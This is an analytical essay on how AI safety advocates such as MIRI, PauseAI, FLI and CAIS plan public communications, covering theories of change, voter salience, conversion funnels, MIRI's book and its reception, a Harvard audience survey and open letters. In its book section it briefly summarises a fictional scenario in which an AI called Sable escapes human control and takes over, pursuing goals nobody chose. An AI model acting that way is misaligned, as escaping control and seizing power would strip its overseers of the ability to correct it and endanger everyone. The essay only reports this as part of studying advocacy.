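# How AI safety advocates plan their communications: audience, message and tone, channels and artifacts

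## The parts of a communications plan and how it is meant to change policy

AI safety advocacy is the attempt by nonprofits, researchers and volunteers to get governments to act on the dangers of advanced AI. Many of these advocates worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. They hold no public office, so most of what they can do is communicate, for example by briefing legislators, publishing books, paying for videos or holding marches. A communications plan chooses among these activities and explains why the chosen ones can be expected to change policy.

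When a group writes that reason out, it produces a theory of change, which states the chain of causes from what the group does to the outcome it wants and the assumption behind each link. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is a short example. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In its chain, protests and articles raise public awareness, awareness leads to public support, support makes politicians feel responsible, and those politicians open negotiations on a treaty. A second chain runs through Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines used to make them. PauseAI reasons that a pause at any one of the three would stop the whole industry.

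Any step in the chain can fail even if the others work. People may hear the warning but disagree with it, or agree but not care much. PauseAI concedes that a politician who understood the risk perfectly might still refuse to slow AI in their own country because of its economic and strategic benefits. Writing the chain down is mainly useful for finding the weak step, since money spent on a step that already works is mostly wasted.

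### Four questions, an ask and a messenger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a communications strategy in May 2024, after it had moved its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. The strategy divides its theory of change under four headings, each with a question: audience (to whom are we speaking?), message and tone (how do we sound?), channels (how do we reach them?) and artifacts (what, concretely, do we produce?).

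An audience is the people a group wants to reach, who may overlap very little with the people who see the result. If a group makes a video for Senate staff and five million teenagers watch it, almost none of the viewers are in the intended audience. The message is the claim, and the tone is how bluntly, cautiously or emotionally the speaker puts it. (MIRI's question covers only the tone, though its heading names both.) A channel is a route, such as a meeting, a newspaper or a podcast, while an artifact is something delivered through it. A group can hand a briefing paper to one legislator or post it on a website for anyone to read, and the effect will probably be different in each case.

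The four headings leave out two choices. One is the ask, the specific action that a group requests of its audience. MIRI states its ask before the four headings, as the objective of the whole plan. The ask should be listed separately because without one, even a convinced official has no action to take, and the group can't check afterwards whether he acted. In a November 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to use their careers against large global problems, Rob Wiblin advised ordinary citizens to end a letter to their representative with one specific request and to ask for a reply.

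The other is the messenger, the person or body the audience sees delivering the message, which is central to Wiblin's article. He argued that AI professionals can't carry the campaign alone, because there are too few of them and because politicians and journalists want to know what ordinary people think. So he told letter writers to give their address and say that they are constituents. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with more than ten years in climate work, argues that AI safety has no equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British body that turns audience research into a free messaging toolkit and trains trusted people to use it. Before such work existed, according to the essay, climate communicators went by instinct and mostly addressed people who already agreed with them. This is one practitioner's testimony, and it doesn't include a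 measure of how much the trained messengers achieved.

### Three routes to policy

A group can try to persuade the officials who decide policy, the advisers those officials trust, or enough of the public that elected officials feel they have to respond. MIRI's plan includes all three approaches.

Direct persuasion assumes that an official who understands the danger will act on it. MIRI holds a strong version of this assumption, that legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they come to see that misaligned superhuman AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) would kill everyone. The "only if" reflects a worry that in ordinary politics, coalitions trade concessions until a bill no longer achieves its purpose. The "if" is more doubtful, because PauseAI's concession about economic and strategic benefits counts against it and because a fully convinced legislator may still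 lack a majority. MIRI also judged that targeting policymakers alone is expensive and probably not enough, since some of them lack the background to check the argument themselves.

That difficulty is the argument for going to advisers. This approach assumes that the advisers are open to the argument and that officials will defer to them on this subject. MIRI put its hopes in a subset of advisers who think carefully about risk, especially those with a background in national security, and did not expect to win over a supermajority of recognised AI experts. The assumption about deference may be the weaker one. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025) warned in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies* that experts and nonpartisan analysts risk becoming irrelevant when people need them most, and that new channels won't fix this unless these experts and analysts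 also rethink how they expect to have influence. If they are right, an expert's endorsement will influence officials less than planners relying on older habits would expect.

The public route has the most steps. Voters must come to rank the issue highly, politicians must notice, and politicians must then respond with the measure the group wants rather than an easier gesture. MIRI's reasoning is that elected policymakers want to please their constituents. Wiblin adds that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster, especially one they were warned about and could have prevented. This fear connects the public route to the direct one, a link the basic scheme leaves out. Even if a legislator ignores a briefing today, it puts a warning on the record that could be used to blame them if something goes wrong.

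All three routes are limited by the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. An official may privately accept an argument but still avoid a proposal outside the window. MIRI therefore sees value in public discussion of its measures even where they are unpopular, and wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it, as others would. Who backs a proposal also affects how extreme it seems. Wiblin told readers to raise "pacing the frontier", a deliberate slowing of AI development, and noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly backed it, so a constituent who brings it up won't sound like a crank.

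### Agreement, salience and who decides

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, not which side they take. Nearly everyone in a population can agree on an issue without ever basing their vote on it.

In late 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it too slow, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), only 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that autumn's congressional elections. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, a point behind gun policy and far behind the economy,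 at 84%. Both surveys asked about importance, but people could agree that the government should keep control of AI without giving anything up, whereas Pew asked about AI alongside issues such as the economy and healthcare and tied the answer to a vote. Even Pew's figure probably overstates how much AI matters to voters, because respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked.

Wiblin starts from this gap. He wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them". In his view, AI risk has to become the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third. If it does, he thinks the US government would have little trouble stopping a race to superintelligence, since only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and the machines come from a handful of factories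 and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He also thinks the public's combined influence is probably larger than that of the AI companies.

Political science gives that last claim some support. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2012) summed up his main finding as business power going down when political salience goes up. The review *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that when most voters are indifferent to an issue, the managers of the affected firms have two strong advantages, their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters to their expertise. Blavatnik School of Government's profile of his work, *Pepper Culpepper*, describes a further advantage that requires no lobbying, "structural power", which comes from politicians anticipating where companies will invest. Once voters start to worry, politicians turn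 their attention to their constituents, and this can offset what business gains from its position.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because Culpepper studied corporate governance, the rules for how companies are run. The knowledge gap between firms and legislators is, if anything, wider in AI, which would make quiet politics favour the firms even more. But AI firms do not all want the same thing, and some of their leaders have called for a slowdown. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) found that, a decade after his book, interest groups' advocacy on issues that get little public attention was still thriving, even in a more turbulent period. The histories of policy change used in the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) credit interest groups nearly as often as legislators and administrators, and give public opinion a comparatively small direct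 role. An advocate could reasonably take this as a reason to work as an interest group and not try to reach the public.

Politicians must also know that an issue matters to voters. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge voters' preferences more accurately when they think an issue matters to voters, but not necessarily when it really does. Butler adds in *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?* that politicians may take unpopular decisions on issues voters care about because they have convinced themselves that voters care less. So a campaign could succeed with the public and still fail in the legislature because nobody told politicians that voters cared. Wiblin's advice to post, write, call and visit is meant to address this problem. He says that automated accounts on social media already give journalists and policymakers the false impression that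 most people oppose regulation.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers, were a major factor for over half of voters. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby and 8% like such leaders. By that measure, AI is already an electoral issue. But a voter who objects to a data center nearby may be content to have it built in the next state, which would do nothing about superintelligence. The strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) relies on mobilising people around everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for broader safeguards.

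Events may do more to raise salience than any campaign. Wiblin expects future AI incidents to bring sudden jumps in concern, and Culpepper, in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, compares scandals to earthquakes that release latent pressure and break up quiet politics. On that view, much of a group's work is preparing proposals in advance, because legislators will reach for whatever is available when concern jumps.

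### Rock, wave and funnel

MIRI divides what it makes into rock content and wave content. Rock content is durable material that should stay useful for years, such as a website, a book or a reference work. Wave content is short-lived material tied to the news, mostly on social media and in the press. Each leads people to the other. For example, someone hears about AI risk on a talk show (wave), looks the group up and finds its website or book (rock), grows more concerned, and subscribes to a newsletter or follows an account (wave), which keeps them thinking about the subject. The plan needs wave content to bring readers to the book, and rock content so that interested viewers find something substantial when they search.

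MIRI drew this cycle partly to see where it was losing people, and concluded that it should build rock first. But a reader can stay in the cycle as drawn for years as a well-informed subscriber without ever doing anything a politician would notice. The cycle needs an exit where MIRI asks readers to act.

Campaigners usually picture that exit as a funnel, the successive stages from first contact to action, with some people lost at each. The share who go on from one stage to the next is the conversion rate. Take some invented numbers. A video gets 1,000,000 views, 1% of viewers click through to a page about writing to their representative, and 20% of those who click send an email:

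1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2,000 emails

Because the stages multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result.

| Change (all figures invented) | Views | Click | Send an email | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Twice the views | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Twice the click rate | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Twice the email rate | 1,000,000 | 1% | 40% | 4,000 |

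Doubling the views may mean paying for a second million, while doubling the click rate may just mean putting the link in a better place. Rates can't exceed 100%, so an email rate of 20% can rise fivefold at most, while views have no such limit. The click rate may also fall as the audience grows, because the second million viewers are likely to be less interested than the first.

The effect of the 2,000 emails also depends on where they go. Spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives, they come to between four and five per member. Wiblin suggests that even this few can matter, because on most issues offices hear from almost nobody, and staff often take one personal letter as a sign of others who worried and never wrote. He cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided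 member. Those are staff members' opinions about influence, which are weaker evidence than changed votes. Wiblin adds that form letters count for much less. A ready-made email that doubles the sending rate but halves the weight of each message therefore gains nothing, though it will look like a success on the campaign's dashboard.

### The ladder of measures

Results come in a rough order: reach, attention, belief, action, policy. Reach is how many people a message got to, which platforms count automatically. Attention is how long they stayed, in minutes watched or pages read. A group has to survey people to measure belief, ideally after showing the message to a random half of them, so that the other half's answers show what people would have thought without it. Action means emails, meetings, donations or votes. Policy is a law, a rule or a treaty.

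Attributing results to a campaign gets harder at each step from video views to constituent emails to laws. A view has one obvious cause. A constituent who sends an email after watching a video may have already planned to write, and click tracking can't show whether they had. A law has dozens of causes over several years. Several groups claim credit for it, its sponsors would rather cite their own convictions than an advertisement, and nobody can observe what the same Congress would have done without the campaign. News also complicates attribution at the lower steps. For example, a group that released a film in August 2026 would struggle to separate the film's effect on opinion from the shift in public attention that September.

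MIRI said the effectiveness of its channels was hard to measure, so it would try a wide range of them. That is reasonable at the start but gives no guidance on when to stop. Other campaigns base their decisions on whatever they can count, which pushes them towards reach. In the hypothetical funnel, a sensational title that doubled the views but halved the click rate would still yield 2,000 emails.

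## A blunt message in a book: MIRI, 2024 to 2026

MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build one. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, but soon decided that this was wrong. From about 2003, the institute worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, and spent most of two decades doing technical research and encouraging others to do the same. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed".

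In January 2024 MIRI said that it had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time, but that the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In 2023 Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on TIME magazine's website for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority.

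Lisa Thiergart, who worked on governance at MIRI, attached a dissent to the January announcement. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

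### The plan of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote the plan. MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also made a smaller request, asking governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical systems needed to halt dangerous development if they later decide to.

MIRI wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, advisers with national security experience, and the general public. It also wanted to keep reaching technical readers, even though most of its material would be introductory. It considered technical readers its most committed advocates and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win over, and it thought only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

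MIRI planned to continue with op-eds, podcasts and press interviews and to add books, videos and possibly film. Its three durable artifacts would be a website making the basic case to newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

MIRI also said it would leave protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others, since neither played to its strengths. It doubted that a demonstration could show the abilities that worried it most before it was too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and it wanted to find another spokesperson.

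The plan contained no targets. When a commenter on MIRI's post asked for some, Duleba answered that the only measure that really mattered was whether humanity survived. She also named a few signs of success she would look for in the first year, including new staff who could write in MIRI's name without supervision, growing website traffic, and reports from people in policy conversations that the materials had helped. Failure, she said, would include a book project "stuck in a quagmire".

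MIRI published *The Problem*, the website's main essay, in December 2024. It takes about 39 minutes to read and predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The book came out on 16 September 2025, and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its message. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence pursuing such goals, they say, would have no reason to keep people alive. They then tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and takes over. Their closing demands include a treaty against further AI progress, international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers in states that defy the treaty.

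MIRI gave three reasons for speaking this bluntly. Commenters on the plan criticized those reasons in 2024, and reviewers of the book continued the argument a year later.

### A gap at the candid end

MIRI wrote that many other groups were already doing the diplomatic, coalition-building work. It claimed that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, so no one was speaking candidly. One commenter's impression of US policymakers supported this. He thought they had heard that AI might help someone make a bioweapon, but not clear arguments about AI systems escaping human control.

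The blogger Scott Alexander gave a different account of the moderates in his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten. He counts himself among them and puts the probability of catastrophe below 25%. He wrote that most people in AI safety are uncertain and looking for the least bad incremental steps, and that both camps honestly believe what they say. If he is right, much of the gap comes from different beliefs rather than timidity, but people who think extinction is nearly certain are still the obvious ones to fill it. When Alexander was making grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it ahead of better-connected groups, and it answered "moral clarity".

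MIRI's blunt message may also harm other AI safety groups. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier described MIRI as increasingly isolated. She wrote that more mainstream safety groups think its position means rejecting valuable work for the sake of policies that nobody can implement and that would tank the global economy if implemented. A commenter had warned in 2024 that each time MIRI claimed more than it could defend, reasonable potential allies would have to distance themselves. MIRI's plan covers the risk that people will discount MIRI or stop inviting it, but not how the chapter on bombing data centers might affect a moderate group's meeting with a legislator who has just read it.

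### Audiences tired of political talk

MIRI also argued that people recognise political speech and automatically discount it, so plain speech will reach them when polished speech doesn't. Alexander noticed that each camp, "coincidentally", thinks its own message is better public relations, which is a reason to distrust both on this point.

A commenter on the plan argued that the professionals who recommend careful language already know that people discount political talk, so this observation can't settle the matter by itself. He wanted MIRI to weigh it against the chance of a backlash or of turning AI risk into a partisan issue. A member of MIRI's staff replied that slowly building connections and political capital is a strategy for ordinary issues, while AI risk needs unusually fast action by several countries at once. The staff member also said that the political parties have not yet taken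 sides on AI risk. The commenter answered that a message that might make an issue partisan could do more damage when the issue is not partisan yet.

He then said he disliked gambles because he expected more time and less danger than MIRI did, which is probably the real disagreement. Duleba called MIRI's own policy proposals "an incredible longshot" and wrote that the staff mostly expect to die. People with that outlook have much less to lose if bluntness backfires than people who think the odds of a good outcome are already fair. Studying communications can't resolve this disagreement, because it depends on how dangerous AI is.

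Another, harsher commenter wrote that doomsday cults are common and that the public would see MIRI as one, so MIRI should begin with what people already dislike about AI, such as lost jobs and copied artwork. (Some campaigners go further and claim that people avoid messages about death altogether.) A third participant answered that the basic idea needs little explaining, since few people would feel safe if a more capable alien species arrived.

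A blunt message also depends heavily on the speaker's record. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, for the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A commenter on the January 2024 announcement worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI and those close to it would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Another reader replied that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong, and a MIRI staff member agreed. That position is honest, but the commenter's concern was that MIRI's mistake would damage other people's credibility too.

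### A demand too large to soften

MIRI's remaining reason, which it called probably the most important, was that only people who accept the full warning will take a step as large as halting an industry worldwide. Legislators who have heard only about a narrower problem, such as biased hiring software, will at best write a good law on that problem.

In an exchange about what MIRI was asking for, a commenter calculated that a ban on training runs larger than the current record would less than double the time available, because better algorithms drive progress at least as fast as bigger computers do. Duleba replied that this made it more important for powerful people to understand the problem, since they could then adapt the measures as conditions changed. His reply strengthens the case for a blunt message, because a softened one might win a cap on training runs but would not produce officials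 who notice when the cap has stopped working.

The argument assumes that the blunt message is accurate. One commenter, who works full time on reducing AI risk, said that MIRI could not defend the words "kill everyone". Even if a misaligned AI took complete control, he estimated a 20% chance of literal extinction and a 50% chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad. He argued that keeping humans alive might take less than a millionth of such an AI's resources, so slight kindness or a bargain could be enough. He suggested that MIRI warn of the death of "high fractions of humanity".

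Duleba answered that her audiences would not find such scenarios reassuring, and that explaining them was a poor use of "weirdness points". Another commenter pointed out that her plan had rejected this same advice to preserve credibility by not seeming weird. A colleague of hers gave a better defence, saying he would not use such confident language if he thought there was even a 10% chance of some small human future surviving, and he thought the chance was far lower. So at least some of the staff mean the phrase literally, which answers a charge of dishonesty, though critics in the thread still thought MIRI had not engaged with the best arguments against it.

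MIRI had promised "the full unvarnished message", but the reviewer for Arc doubted that the book delivered it. In his view, the book plays down its authors' transhumanism, the hope that people will re-engineer themselves into more intelligent descendants, in order to build a coalition for stopping AI now. The book does make military strikes impossible to miss, whereas Alexander would have written only that the treaty follows the usual arms control playbook. MIRI seems willing to soften much of its message, but not its warning about the danger or its demand to stop AI.

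The reviewers found the book weaker at persuading readers. Collier argued that the demand for strict chip controls follows from particular beliefs, above all fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human ability to far above it. By her count, the concept gets two sentences in the introduction. Someone who accepts the danger but expects gradual progress could reasonably prefer years of testing and monitoring to a ban. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed. The rejoinder *Contra Collier on IABIED* agreed with her that details matter but called her review disappointing. It credited Alexander with a reasonable job of probing the disagreements without losing the big picture.

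Yet Alexander made a similar complaint. He thought the invented computing technique that suddenly makes Sable dangerous looked designed to make the story fit the authors' expectations. He also found the details of how the treaty would work the least interesting part, since countries that agree on arms control can generally carry it out. He wanted to know how anyone would get them to agree. MIRI had planned to put the complications in the online reference, so people who read only the book won't see them.

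### What the book achieved

The book reached #8 and then #7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported other early signs of strong sales, including eighth place in nonfiction on Apple Books. The ranking is weaker evidence of interest among the general public than it seems, because MIRI's community helped with the launch. In March 2026 MIRI thanked the community and wrote that the book might never have made the list without its help.

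Reviews were mixed. Transformer's *Book Review* thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read, while The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as third-rate science fiction with poor technical and geopolitical analysis. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for the national security site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Alexander had complaints but called it impressive and would recommend it to ordinary people. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct. The book's tone had an effect MIRI wanted here, because it made that question harder to avoid than a milder book would have.

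The list of supporters is harder to reconcile with the prediction that bluntness isolates advocates. MIRI (2025) named the eminent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general and several former National Security Council directors. Whoopi Goldberg, the centre-left columnist Matt Yglesias and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon also endorsed the book. Praising the book doesn't commit anyone to the treaty it proposes, but these people were willing to be publicly associated with its blunt title.

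Most claims about influence come from MIRI. At the end of 2025 it reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that its meetings with policymakers were more productive than a year before, and that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. Duleba had said she would look for this kind of sign. But MIRI did not name the members, and they may have been polite because it employs the book's authors. MIRI added that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

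Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book during a hearing in January 2026, and mentioned it the next month when announcing that he was pushing legislation. Yudkowsky and Soares, with other researchers, briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on efforts to legislate a ban in both the United States and Britain. Later that month, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Critics in 2024 had called such a demand hopeless. Now a senator had put it in a bill, though the bill was national and lacked the worldwide agreement that MIRI considers essential.

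It is unclear how much of this MIRI caused. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* linked that month's alarm in both parties to a departing Anthropic researcher whose warning went viral. It quoted a policy adviser who said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If so, two years of books and briefings had not reached most of Congress. The briefings may well have influenced Sanders, who was already holding events on the subject in the spring. Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

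### What it cost

All this came from a small team. MIRI counted about seven full-time communications staff at the end of 2025, including Yudkowsky and Soares. It expected its total spending that year to be about $7.1M. Its median budget for 2026 was about $8M, including $3.2M for outreach. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned.

MIRI then held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6M. A foundation had promised to match the first $1.6M, so donors had to supply the other $4.4M. They gave $1.8M, about 41% of that, for a total of $3.4M. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that about 350 people donated, 195 of them for the first time. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have kept some past supporters away. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* wrote that other organisations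 have to explain to careful funders why they are the best use of the money, and he hoped MIRI had concrete answers too.

Two gifts soon made up the shortfall. An anonymous donor gave $2.9M in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10M shortly afterwards. With the fundraiser's proceeds, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz alone gave nearly three times what the fundraiser had brought in, so MIRI's ability to pay for its communications now depends far more on one or two rich sympathisers than on the millions of people who, by its count, have seen the interviews.

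### The Harvard survey

The best measurement of the message's effect on listeners comes from a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares presented the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and 89 could be matched across the two.

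The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The reported rise from 50% to 70% uses the midpoints of those ranges, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

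| Familiarity with the topic beforehand | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All (including one with none) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, which asked a similar question but without the assumption about unimpeded companies. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards.

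There was no control group either. The surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. But people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Forty people who took the first survey have no matching second one. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise overstates the real one. Both authors were on stage that evening, and one of them was arguing for the conclusion.

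The survey gives fair evidence that an hour of argument changes the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. That fits MIRI's decision to make mostly introductory material. The result for experts is less encouraging for an institute that wants technical readers to scrutinise its case, but only two of the ten changed their answers, so it could easily be chance. The survey didn't test the effect of bluntness. To do that, the organisers would have had to randomly assign half the audience to a milder version of the talk, then ask both halves a few weeks later what they believed and whether they had contacted anyone in government.

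### Less writing, more reacting

For 2026, MIRI expected to produce less new content and to use its existing library to help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences. It also wanted to spend more time responding to news. Its durable writing, the "rock" in the plan's terms, was in place, but its commentary on events, the "wave", had always been weak. In 2024 Duleba had admitted that her recent hires were more interested in durable writing than in commenting on events.

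MIRI had the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust. A YouTube presenter can repeat the book's argument unchanged to viewers who would never read a book by Yudkowsky, and 80,000 Hours and the animation channel Rational Animations have both made videos based on the book. MIRI also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats work, a job the 2024 plan had not included.

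By MIRI's count, its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. It then launched AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week. MIRI conceded that long-time readers might be surprised that it covered jobs, privacy and AI-generated junk as well as extinction. It hoped readers who came for those subjects would become more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. This is close to what the harsher commenter of 2024 recommended, except that MIRI still states its conclusion about extinction in full.

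MIRI also published an op-ed in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, urging the US government to lead a worldwide halt. Its governance researchers wrote a sample treaty and a plain-language summary of it. By June the book was out in at least seven other languages, and more recently MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies. MIRI has kept to its decision not to organise protests, though Soares agreed to speak at one in March.

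Soares has also taken on much of the public speaking, which partly meets the 2024 aim of relying less on Yudkowsky. In October he told an interviewer that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%, and that governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI. He also mentioned that he doesn't save for retirement. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) led with his retirement savings and didn't mention his call for a halt to training until halfway through.

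## Open letters and one-sentence statements

Unlike MIRI's book, a signed statement gives readers little or no argument to judge, so it persuades people mostly through its list of signatories. The organisers keep the text short enough for a journalist to quote and release it with their most impressive names, and officials and the public hear about both from the news. Journalists care a lot about the names. In October 2025, Bloomberg ran the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and Transformer ran *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The signatories who attract coverage are often not the ones whose support is evidence about AI. Of the people in those headlines, only Hinton is a leading AI researcher.

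Signatures can also change what experts are willing to say. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy, gave this as the purpose of its *Statement on AI Risk*. In the preamble, it wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern, so that each worried expert would know about the others. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that even people working in AI wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers". CAIS responded to this reluctance to speak by looking for a sentence that hundreds of people would sign, while MIRI later responded by speaking bluntly itself.

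Open letters rely on their signatories' names as evidence, so false names are a serious problem. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, had this problem with its pause letter of March 2023. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed, as FLI admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Two months later, CAIS confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

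### Four texts

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. In about 600 words, FLI called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for the harm AI causes. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The number of signatories later reached 31,810.

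On 30 May 2023, CAIS released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories including five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders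 and an AI adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Anyone can sign, and FLI now counts 134,015 signatures. An earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a petition by another group, Ekō. Such totals mostly measure how many members of the public the organisers reached, and are weak evidence of expert opinion.

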